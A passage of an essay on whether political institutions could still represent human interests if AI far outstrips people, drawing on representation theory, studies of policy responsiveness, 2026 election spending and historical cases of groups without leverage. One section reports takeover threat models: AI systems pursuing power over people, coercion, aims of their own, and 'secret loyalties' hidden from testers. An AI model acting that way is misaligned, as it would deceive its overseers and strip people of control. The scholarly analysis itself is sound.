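# Whether ordinary political institutions can represent human interests under far more capable AI

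## What it means for institutions to represent people, and what "far more capable" means

Elections, courts and markets give uneven protection to many people who could not protect themselves by strength or skill. A voter who knows no economics has the same vote as the finance minister. A tenant can take a property company to court, and shoppers decide which goods sell even if they could not make any of them. People disagree about whether this protection would last if artificial intelligence (AI) systems became more capable than any human. One side argues that institutions already work despite enormous differences in human ability. The other replies that they work only because the strong still need the weak, or because the weak can still check what the strong are doing.

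Suppose AI systems outperform every person, and they manage the firms, do the research, draft the laws and prepare the court cases. A pensioner in this economy still has a vote, a savings account and a right to sue, and her legal rights are unchanged. Those rights don't settle whether her pension keeps up with prices, whether her savings keep buying what she needs, or whether she would win against her bank if it changed the terms of her account. These outcomes must instead depend on who prepares the decisions and what they would lose by ignoring her.

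### Formal and effective representation

Most discussions of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing people as making them "present again" in decisions that others take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sorts her account into four views. Symbolic representation concerns what a representative stands for in people's eyes, and descriptive representation concerns whether the representative resembles them. Neither does much to protect people's material interests, such as a pensioner's income. The formalistic view covers authorisation (how somebody comes to hold the office) and accountability (whether constituents can punish the office-holder or get a response). The substantive view concerns whether the representative advances policies that serve the people represented.

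The formalistic view includes no standard for how well a representative acts. One can check that the pensioner's member of parliament won a fair election and that she can vote against him next time, but both can be true while her pension loses a third of its value.

Formal representation means having the legal means to influence outcomes: a vote, standing in court, and the right to own property and make contracts. This sense is somewhat wider than Pitkin's, but it has a precedent in Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's typology, set out in the encyclopedia, which includes courts and markets among seven mechanisms that constrain unelected international bodies. Effective representation means that outcomes respond to a person's interests. If an AI boom happens to make the pensioner rich, but nobody would have done anything had it made her poor, she was lucky but not effectively represented.

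Formal and effective representation can each exist without the other. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way describe regimes that hold regular elections, mostly without massive fraud, but whose incumbents abuse state resources, harass the opposition and deny it adequate media coverage. Citizens in these regimes can vote, but their votes have little effect. A charity, on the other hand, may advocate effectively for a group whose members never chose it.

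People disagree about what interests are. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, held on Pitkin's reading that an interest has an objective reality, unattached to anybody in particular. Others go by the preferences that people express. The two views diverge further once a representative can plausibly claim to know the pensioner's interests better than she does. The word "aligned" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can describe an AI system that in fact pursues what its principal wants or one that pursues what is in its principal's interest. The principal is the party on whose behalf something is done, and the agent is the party that does it. If the pensioner wanted to put her savings into a bad investment, a system aligned with her wishes would help her, while one aligned with her interests might refuse.

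To hold an agent to account, a principal also needs some ability of their own. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two models of representation, which she thinks real politics always mixes. In the sanctions model, constituents monitor their representative's conduct and reward or punish it. In the selection model, they concentrate on choosing someone who already has independent reasons to do what the constituents want, and who afterwards mostly owes them explanations. To use sanctions, constituents must be able to recognise bad work, and to select well they must be able to tell a real motive from a good imitation.

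### Bounded and radical gaps

A capability gap is the difference between what two parties can do across the tasks that matter. It is bounded if the weaker party can still judge the stronger party's work, and radical if it cannot. A pensioner who cannot repair her boiler still knows by evening whether the house is warm, so the gap between her and the heating engineer is bounded. The size of the gap hardly matters if she has a reliable test of the result in time to act on it.

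A recent case in mathematics shows how wide the gap can be between the ability to do something and the ability to check it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and credited the crucial steps to Anthropic's model Claude. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he released only code for Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, because a machine-generated written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that by the next day Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run the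 check on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications.

If the claim holds up, mathematicians can know that the proof is right before any of them understands why. The proof checker, Lean, limits the gap where correctness is concerned, but it cannot confirm that the theorem stated at the top of the file is the famous one, so people have to read the statement and check.

No tool can check a pension reform the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. The reform's effects take decades to appear, nobody can rerun the country without it, and citizens disagree about what it should achieve. So the same AI system might be at a bounded distance from people in mathematics and a radical distance in legislation. A principal who can't judge the reform herself might rely on an AI delegate, meaning an AI system that negotiates, litigates, buys or takes part in politics for one person or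 group, but she would then have to judge whether the delegate is reliable.

For now the gap is uneven, and in late 2026 AI systems do best where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe fast progress on tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at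 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The sceptic Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that models reach 80% success on real research tasks only at lengths of about nine minutes (Google) and 16 minutes (OpenAI), while benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. Some safety researchers expect AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027, on premises that Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls "hotly contested".

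### Why capability is not power, and what disempowerment means

Power is the ability to get one's way against others' resistance. Capability is one source of power, but wealth, numbers, office and legal rights often matter more. Ministers, for example, overrule advisers who know far more than they do. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that is seriously worried about AI, acknowledges that having very good AI does not automatically put its owner in charge of key institutions, because the people who run them now will fight to keep control. Still, capability can bring wealth and office over time, so the difference between capability and power offers less protection the longer a capability gap lasts.

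*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains power-to, and so do the patients. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, somebody loses by definition. The argument that people will lose if AI systems gain power, because one party's gain is another's loss, confuses the two. AI systems are expected to seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal, but that is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. To conclude that people will lose, one must also show that the systems would acquire illegitimate power over them, or would gather or use power-to in ways that leave people with less, for instance by taking up land and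 other limited resources.

Bales then distinguishes three possible meanings of "disempowerment". He defines domination as illegitimate power over someone; in the broad sense, it means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, which includes food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses influence over the shape of civilisation.

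A person can suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well on them while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy for a civilisation in which humans have no say. Nobody in this scenario is incapacitated, but humanity is largely disenfranchised. He leaves somewhat open whether to call this "disempowerment", since the answer depends partly on how bad one thinks it is. The pensioner is in a more modest version of the same position, with a warm flat and a reliable income but a vote that changes nothing.

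Bales argues that the likelihood of the severe forms depends on what AI systems aim for and how much of it they aim for. A system whose goal is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has little reason to control anyone, but a system whose goal is to make ever more money by any means has reason to treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales calls goals like the second "broadly scoped" and thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have them.

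The likelihood of coercion also depends on a system's ability, but does not always rise with it. A weak system cannot overpower people, and an extremely strong one would have little reason to control them, because it would gain little from their labour and they would pose little threat to it. Coercion makes most sense for systems in between, in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, though he is unsure that such a zone exists. Even there, trade might take fewer resources than force. This is little comfort to the pensioner, because a system seeking land or energy can deprive her of both even if it has no use for her obedience. Bales notes that if people are of no value to AI systems, the systems lose one incentive to avoid harming them. People would also have lost their leverage, meaning what a group can make others lose by withholding its work, taxes, military service or consent.

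Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment relatively strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people, pursue broadly scoped goals and seek power without limit. However, he regards the existing arguments for those assumptions as speculative.

### Three cases

His analysis is about AI systems that act for themselves, and he defines disenfranchisement accordingly. By his definition, humanity keeps its influence even if a single dictator wields all of it. That does not help the pensioner, whose prospects depend heavily on whom the AI systems serve. Arguments that hold when the systems serve one group of people often fail when they serve another.

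If far more capable AI systems serve only a few people, such as the owners of an AI company or a head of state, those few might be able to do without everyone else. Large undertakings have so far needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and whoever runs such a project has to persuade its workers that it is at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours argues that AI workforces would remove the need for so many human workers, and with it part of a government's selfish reason to look after its citizens. But it also points out that competition between developers could keep strong models available to everyone, and that rivals of the few would have strong reasons to resist.

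Alignment does not remove this worry and may well make it worse, because soldiers and clerks sometimes refuse orders and a system perfectly aligned with its owner's wishes would not. The worry also doesn't depend on AI being far more capable than people. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and says the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

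People's interests would still conflict even in the hopeful case where AI systems serve everyone, each pursuing what its principals want or what is good for them. A pensioner wants a higher pension and younger taxpayers want lower taxes, and perfectly aligned AI delegates would only press both claims more skilfully. Serving people's wishes also requires understanding them, which does not come automatically with raw ability. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's model of November 2026 solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

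The deeper worry is that people will hand over decisions to AI. If the systems decide better, people have a standing reason to let them, and may end up with no influence even though nobody set out to take it away. Writers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the broader process in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them there. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Many in the field agree, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, which adds that strong forces would push towards a handover even if the systems were aligned, and that the known alternatives look worse in one way or another. Bales mentions a related route, in which AI makes the world too complex for people to understand well enough to steer.

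Finally, suppose the systems pursue aims of their own. Then the pensioner's vote, savings and lawsuit are worth something only if respecting them is useful to the systems, or if the systems' aims include some concern for people. Alignment would remove this worry, but only because an aligned system is defined as one without such aims.

The three cases could look the same to the pensioner. 80,000 Hours describes "secret loyalties", in which developers build systems that behave as intended in public but secretly work for a small group, and warns that even rigorous testing might miss them. A system with its own aims could have similar reasons to appear helpful. Under a bounded gap, the pensioner or someone she trusts could find out which case she is in by examining what the systems do. Under a radical gap, she might have no way to tell, even if she receives a good pension and courteous service.

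## The argument from existing inequality among people

Elections, courts and markets have never required the people who use them to be equals. That is the starting point of the hopeful argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People already differ greatly in wealth, skill and organisation.
2. Elections, courts and markets nevertheless give weaker people a real share of influence and income.
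3. The gap between people and far more capable AI would be a larger gap of the same kind.
4. So these institutions would still give people a real share.

The most striking inequalities that institutions have coped with are inequalities of wealth, but the argument's conclusion is about a gap in capability. Elon Musk gave $486 million to political committees for the American elections of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). That is more than 10,000 years of a typical American pension. No one reasons 10,000 times as well as another person, and abilities that matter in politics, such as persuading people or spotting a lie, vary far less than fortunes do.

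The argument also has to assume that the weaker party's share shrinks slowly, or stops shrinking, as the gap grows, because a larger gap of the same kind could be too large. Research on money and politics bears on this assumption, and on whether ordinary people have much of a share to begin with.

### How far policy follows ordinary opinion

The best-known test is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which compared what Americans of different incomes wanted with what the federal government then did. It used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about whether respondents favoured or opposed a particular policy change. From the answers, Gilens and Page estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution and those at the 90th percentile, whom they call affluent. Research assistants then searched news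 reports and government records to find out whether the change had happened within four years.

Gilens and Page also wanted to know what organised interests were after. For each proposal they counted the groups on either side, from a list of reputedly powerful lobbies and ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Groups that were only "somewhat" for or against counted as half. The net alignment of interest groups was then

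ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1).

The logarithms make each extra group count for less. If no group opposes a proposal, the first group to strongly support it adds 0.69 to the score and the eleventh adds 0.09.

Gilens and Page found that average citizens had little or no influence on policy once affluent citizens and interest groups were taken into account. When they modelled each group separately, the coefficients were 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for affluent citizens and 0.59 for interest groups. When they put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the other two barely changed. With the other two groups held constant, a policy change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and about a 45% chance if four in five did. For average citizens,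 the chance stayed around 30% whether almost nobody or almost everybody wanted the change.

Interest groups did not make up for this. Business groups together had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups, and their preferences were slightly negatively correlated with those of average citizens. Pensioners would do better than most people, since the AARP, the large American association for older people, tended to favour the same policies as average citizens.

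However, Gilens and Page also report that the preferences of average and affluent Americans correlate at 0.78, so ordinary people often get what they want because richer people want it too. They call this "democracy by coincidence".

Their critics put much more weight on the agreement. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), reexamined the same questions and found majorities of rich and middle-income people on the same side about nine times in ten. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, which looks very little like oligarchy. But most proposals fail regardless of who supports them, so many of those wins only kept policy the same. The disagreements also covered matters as important as taxes, trade and corporate regulation. And the "affluent" in these data had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars,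 so they were far less rich than someone like Elon Musk.

When two groups' opinions move together this closely, a modest error in estimating how accurately the polls measured either group's opinions can shift the apparent influence from one group to the other. Gilens and Page corrected for measurement error, but their result depends on that correction being right. Their model also explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

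European research suggests a similar tilt toward the rich, though estimates of its size differ. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, in *Not Just Money* (2021), found that German policy followed the opinions of the rich and was unrelated, or even negatively related, to those of the poor. German politicians depend much less on private donations than American ones do, so campaign money can't be the whole explanation. Persson and Sundell, in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), compared European countries and found a small advantage for the rich.

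My reading of this evidence would be too generous to either side if it treated influence and outcomes as the same thing.

Ordinary people in rich democracies get much of what they want, but their influence accounts for only part of this. The near-zero estimate of that influence is probably too low, though, because it covers only proposals that somebody thought worth a poll question. A count of which proposals passed also misses influence that keeps proposals from being made. For example, politicians rarely propose abolishing state pensions, and one likely reason is that pensioners vote.

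The critics' defence creates a problem for the hopeful argument. If ordinary people do well because the rich mostly want the same things, their share depends on that overlap, which seems to shrink as the gap between them grows. Gilens and Page cite a 2011 survey in which the views of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, but only at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. If AI systems have aims of their own, those aims might not overlap with ordinary people's at all.

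### What money bought in the 2026 elections

Extra wealth does not always bring extra political power. Musk was among the largest donors in the November 2026 elections, but only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won. He spent at least $215 million on Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, and Paxton received just under 43% of the vote.

AI companies and investors spent less, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger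 safeguards.

The totals depend on what one counts. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on such money, puts donations from AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million by late September in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Spending was lower. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own figures, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Stan cites a tracker that found $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference may come from state races, such as the Florida governor's race, on which Leading the Future spent $2 million or more.

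Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 had won with two races still undecided, but many of them were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. In the most expensive race, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, though to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Stan reports that the industry's largest bet on a competitive general election race failed in South Carolina, where Darline Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election night.

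The losses don't show that money hardly matters. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses midterm elections and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, so many of these candidates might have lost with any budget. The same article reports that opponents of a proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth in California outspent its supporters 250 to 1, and that on election night the proposal looked likely to fail.

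Money is probably most effective at blocking policy changes. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. An American AI bill must pass both houses of Congress, which in practice takes 60 votes in the Senate, and it usually needs the president's signature. Opponents can stop it at any one of these stages. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in an exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Those voters could block data centres directly, but they have no comparable way to make Congress regulate the companies that use them.

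So the elections support the premise that large numbers of voters can still beat money, at least sometimes. They are weaker evidence about differences in capability, because the gap between the donors and the voters was bounded, in the sense used earlier. Voters could form a view of a data centre in their own town, and officials counted the votes in the ordinary way.

### Hobbes and Hume on the power to resist

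Whether the gap between AI and people would be a larger version of the gaps among people depends on what has made those gaps tolerable. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that they are too small for anyone to be safe through strength alone. He granted that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but held that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others. Everybody therefore has a reason to accept a common government. He added that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so they should be treated as equals even if they are not.

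Hobbes based God's right to rule on irresistible power, and remarked that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. People set up governments by consent because none of them could win by force. By the same reasoning, an AI system that people could neither destroy nor outwit would not need their consent, and neither would a small group of owners protected by such a system.

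People who can kill their rulers do not necessarily get a share in government. China had gunpowder by the ninth century, and a peasant rebel founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, but emperors ruled until 1912. Hobbes himself favoured an absolute sovereign. Rough equality of force may give rulers a reason to keep the peace with their subjects, but it does not determine how much the subjects get.

David Hume came closer to the AI case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we wanted. For Hume, justice consists of rules that people keep because the rules are useful to them, and rules for dealing with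 such creatures would not be useful to us.

If AI becomes far more capable than people, people might be the weaker party. A pensioner could then have a warm flat without any right to it, which would be domination even if nobody ever disturbed her.

Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), criticises theories that derive justice from a bargain among rough equals, because they leave out people with severe disabilities, who she argues are owed justice and not only charity. If she is right, the strong owe justice to the weak however large the gap between them. But the hopeful argument depends on how the strong would behave, and Hume could still be right about how they tend to behave.

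Laws that protect severely disabled people also count against the prediction, since legislators have little to fear from the people these laws protect. But legislators have disabled relatives and may become disabled themselves. It is unclear how much of the protection would survive if the stronger party had no such ties.

### What would be different about AI

AI would differ from powerful people in at least five ways. Some are differences of kind, which here means they would remove something that now protects weaker people. Others are differences of size, which would only put more strain on that protection.

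A developer that has trained an AI system can run as many copies as it has chips and electricity for, whereas a brilliant lobbyist can attend only one meeting at a time, and producing another takes decades. In politics, small groups have usually relied on money and skill while the majority has relied on numbers, and copying would give small groups numbers too. Gilens and Page found that the average business group was about as influential as the average mass-membership group, and that business did better overall mainly because about twice as many business groups took part on each issue. Copying could make that ratio enormous. Where the law counts people, as in an election, this would be only a change of degree, because copies have no votes. It could be a change of kind in lobbying or drafting laws, where the amount of work matters, because copying could remove the majority's advantage in numbers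 altogether.

Copies of an AI system might also agree with one another more than powerful people do. In 2026, rich donors financed both sides of the debate over AI regulation, and Gilens and Page found almost no correlation between what affluent citizens and business groups wanted. Such disagreements help weaker people because each side looks for allies. If one AI system did most of the important work, weaker people might have no such disagreements to use.

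AI's greater speed seems to differ from existing inequalities mostly in degree. Computers already trade shares far faster than any person can follow, and stock exchanges deal with this by halting trade automatically when prices fall too far. People could impose similar delays on AI systems if they could enforce them. The exception is irreversible harm, because an election two years away can't prevent or undo a permanent decision made in an afternoon.

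The breadth of AI systems' abilities is more worrying than it looks because it can turn a bounded gap into a radical one, which is a change of kind. Human experts are strong in one field and ordinary in the rest, so a surgeon and a lawyer may each need the other's help. This also means that somebody who can't judge an expert can usually find another expert who can. If AI systems were better than everyone at everything, no human expert could judge them, and the pensioner would have to ask one AI system to check another.

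Powerful people share many experiences with everyone else. They were once helpless children, they fall ill, and they grow old if they live long enough. A billionaire's mother may care about the state of hospitals as much as a pensioner does. These shared experiences probably explain part of the agreement between affluent and average citizens, although no one has measured how much. Death also ends the rule of dictators whom nobody could remove. An AI system has no childhood and need not die. Training on human writing could give these systems human concerns, but learning about old age from text is different from expecting to grow old. Inequality between people and AI systems with their own aims would therefore differ in kind from inequality among people. AI that serves a few people would change much less, because its owners are still human.

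The last difference is that AI might not need people, who would then lose their leverage. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, traces that leverage to industrialisation, when states and employers became unusually dependent on ordinary citizens. The post presents this history as a hypothesis and concedes that there is no accepted theory of what caused democracy.

One commenter answered that AI only makes an existing gap much wider, and that democracy has always relied on a fiction that people are equally able to make decisions. This may well be true, but people can depend on those who are less able than they are. A minister can depend completely on a driver who is less able than she is at nearly everything, and can do without an equally able rival. A wider gap does not necessarily end this dependence, and the dependence could end while the gap was still modest. If the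 leverage that comes from being needed has protected weaker people, the size of the gap is the wrong basis for the hopeful argument.

### Firms and states already exceed any individual

Defenders of the argument have a good reply to most of this list. A large company can do things that no single person could do or fully understand, and a state can imprison anybody. Neither has a childhood, and both can act in thousands of places at once, outlive their founders, and combine more kinds of expertise than any individual has. Yet the pensioner deals with companies and government offices every week, and she sometimes wins. If copying, breadth and long life made political institutions useless, those institutions would have stopped working long ago.

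The usual reply is that firms and states consist of people, who have consciences, families and votes and sometimes refuse to go along. In 2026, for example, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after strong objections from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit. Obedient AI systems doing the same jobs would not have objected.

The rejoinder has limits, because an organisation staffed by people can still treat outsiders badly. Business groups consist of people, and Gilens and Page found that what these groups wanted ran slightly against the wishes of average citizens. States have committed terrible crimes with the help of their human officials. But leaders who rely on human staff must keep a large number of people willing to work for them, which rules out some of what the leaders might otherwise do.

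This makes the comparison with firms and states partly a question of degree. A bank that replaces half its staff with AI still needs the other half, and its directors can still go to prison. As it needs fewer people, its record of treating customers tolerably becomes a poorer guide to how it will treat them in future. That record could be a much better guide for one bank than for another with equally capable AI, if the first still needed thousands of willing employees and the second needed only its owner.

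## How groups without bargaining power have been treated

Some groups have long had very little leverage, and the strong have treated them in very different ways. Pensioners and children mostly live well in rich countries, while other groups lost their land, their freedom or their lives. The second premise of the hopeful argument is that institutions give weaker people a real share, so it matters which of these groups got a share and what secured it.

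### Pensioners and children

Most retired people do little paid work, and the younger people whose taxes pay for state pensions could vote to stop paying, but they have mostly done the opposite. The official poverty rate among Americans aged 65 and over fell from 35% in 1959 to about 10% in 2023. Since 2011 Britain's policy has been to raise its basic state pension every year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, though it suspended the wage part once. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent for people who think humanity could live comfortably beside far more capable AI, a future the economist Robin Hanson compares to retirement.

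Retired people's votes partly explain why governments protect their pensions. In the American election of 2020, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, against 51% of those under 25. But when Parliament created Britain's first state pension in 1908, for poor people over 70, most of the early recipients were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. Many working people had elderly parents whom they would otherwise have had to support, and they hoped to grow old themselves. For the same reasons, a pension cut today hurts many people who are still working.

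Children have no vote and earn almost nothing. A three-year-old is so much less capable than her parents that she cannot judge whether they are managing her life well. Most children still do well, because their parents love them and can vote, sue and complain to the school on their behalf. The state also has a reason to look after them, since they will later work and pay taxes.

American children can't vote, and by the official measure they were more likely than pensioners to be poor in 2023, with 15% in poverty. But the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which also counts taxes, non-cash benefits and medical costs, puts both groups at about 14%. Lacking the vote may disadvantage children, but these figures don't show whether it does.

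Parents do not always protect their children's interests. In 1833 Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, many of whose parents had depended on their wages. Children without parents nearby often fared much worse. Between the 1860s and 1970, British charities and public bodies sent more than 100,000 poor children to Canada, Australia and other parts of the empire. Many worked as farm labourers or servants, and later inquiries documented widespread abuse. Some organisers falsely told children that their parents were dead. These children were as incapable as other children and as likely to be useful when they grew up, but nobody close to them could object.

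### Legal rights without protection

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. It was in force when Black citizens of the South lost the vote. According to the Center for History and New Media's *One Vote Less*, the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

Judge John Minor Wisdom traced the history of Black voting in Louisiana in a federal court ruling, *United States v. Louisiana* (1963). The federal troops who had protected Black voters after the Civil War left the state in 1877, but Black men continued to register, and in 1888 they slightly outnumbered white men on the rolls. Wisdom suggested that fear of another federal intervention may have kept the state from stopping them. Every party sought Black votes, and those votes were decisive in many parishes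 (counties) in the elections of 1892 and 1896. But it is doubtful how freely people cast them. The governor who won in 1896 ran on white supremacy and did best where Black registration was highest, which is hard to explain unless votes were bought or invented.

Louisiana's ruling Democrats feared that white voters might split and leave Black voters holding the balance of power. They called a constitutional convention in 1898, which set literacy and property tests for registration. A "grandfather clause" exempted men who could have voted at the start of 1867, as well as their sons and grandsons. Louisiana still barred Black men from voting at that date. The legislature also made everyone register again. The state had 650,804 Black residents, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day May 12, 1898*, but only 5,320 Black voters remained on the rolls by March 1900. The number of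 white voters also fell, from about 164,000 to 125,000. By 1910 the number of Black voters had fallen to 730.

The courts took decades to undo Louisiana's exclusion of Black voters. After the Supreme Court rejected grandfather clauses in 1915, the state required applicants to interpret a passage of the state or federal constitution. The local registrar chose the passage and judged the answer. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, compared parishes and found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points where registrars used this rule, while white registration barely changed. A federal court struck down the rule in 1963, in an opinion by Judge John Minor Wisdom.

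Losing the vote hurt Black Southerners' schools. In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012), Suresh Naidu estimated that poll taxes and literacy tests cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10% to 23%, with no significant effect on white schools. Southern farms depended on Black workers at the time, so being economically useful did not protect their votes or their schools. Their best leverage was probably moving away, as about six million did between 1910 and 1970. They went north and west, where they could vote, and their votes gave national politicians a reason to care about civil rights.

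Native American landowners had a legal claim on the federal government. Under an 1887 law, the government divided much reservation land into individual plots but kept the title in trust for the owners. It collects rent, timber payments and oil royalties on the land and is supposed to pass the money on. The Bureau of Indian Affairs reports receipts of about $298 million for more than 384,000 individual accounts in fiscal year 2009.

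The US government admitted in court that it did not know how many Indian trust accounts it was supposed to run or how much was in each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012). The Treasury had also allowed officials to destroy old records. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Reservation in Montana, led a class action over the accounts in 1996. She complained that the government was mismanaging "our own money" and that "we can't fire them", in a statement quoted in Berger's *Elouise Cobell*.

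A judge ruled in 1999 that the government had breached its duties, and in 2003 he ordered a full historical accounting. A month later Congress suspended any obligation to carry one out, citing a possible cost of more than $6 billion, and it later capped the funding. An appeals court struck down most of the judge's order and eventually removed him from the case for bias. His successor found that the money Congress had provided made a proper accounting impossible, and awarded $455.6 million. The plaintiffs had asked for about $47 billion, most of it for the benefit the government had gained by holding their money. In 2009 the appeals court overturned the finding of impossibility and sent the case back.

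The parties settled that December for $3.4 billion, with $1.4 billion for the account holders' claims and $2 billion for buying up small fractional shares in land. The plaintiffs had turned down $7 billion in 2007, as JURIST reports in *Obama administration announces $3.4 billion Indian Trust settlement* (2009). Cobell said they were owed significantly more but had to settle because account holders were dying every day.

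It is hard to say how unfair this was. The judge had found serious faults in the plaintiffs' calculations, and the settlement was several times what he had awarded, so the lawsuit did achieve something. But the government owed the money and also controlled the budget for finding out how much it owed. This had little to do with a difference in ability, since Cobell was a banker and could have checked the accounts herself if it had kept them properly.

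### Useful but unable to refuse

Enslaved people in Britain's Caribbean colonies produced highly valuable sugar, but they had no vote, and their owners could flog them for refusing to work. In 1833 Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act, which freed about 800,000 people from August 1834. Most of them had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay, until 1838. Parliament also voted £20 million in compensation, all for the owners, which was about 40% of the government's annual spending.

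Historians disagree about why Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833. More than a million people in Britain signed petitions against slavery that year, many of them women, who, like the enslaved, could not vote. The planters' allies had lost many of their seats under the Reform Act of 1832. Tens of thousands of enslaved people had also joined an uprising in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, after which the authorities executed more than 300. The uprising made slavery look dangerous and expensive to keep. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once the sugar colonies were in economic decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable when the campaign against the slave trade succeeded in 1807. If Drescher is right, moral pressure and fear of revolt probably mattered more than Williams allowed.

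Enslaved people were far more useful to the British economy than pensioners are today, yet Britain treated them far worse. Usefulness gives a group leverage only if its members can withhold what they provide; otherwise, it gives more powerful people a reason to keep controlling them. The terms of abolition also reflected who had leverage. Slave owners, who could obstruct the law in Parliament and the colonies, were compensated, while the people they had enslaved were not.

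Farmed animals are also extremely useful, and the capability gap between them and people is the widest of all. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most are chickens, and those raised for meat on modern farms typically live for about six weeks. The animals cannot organise or bargain, so what protection they have comes from people who care about them. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters backed a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very tight confinement. Most consumers, however, still buy the cheaper meat from intensive farms.

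The gap in mental ability between humans and other species does not explain how people treat them. Pigs do about as well as dogs on many tests of learning, but America's federal Animal Welfare Act covers many dogs and excludes pigs raised for food. Millions of people live with dogs, while pigs are closer to the weaker creatures Hume described, who could rely only on human compassion.

### Tasmania, and the dispute over what it means for AI

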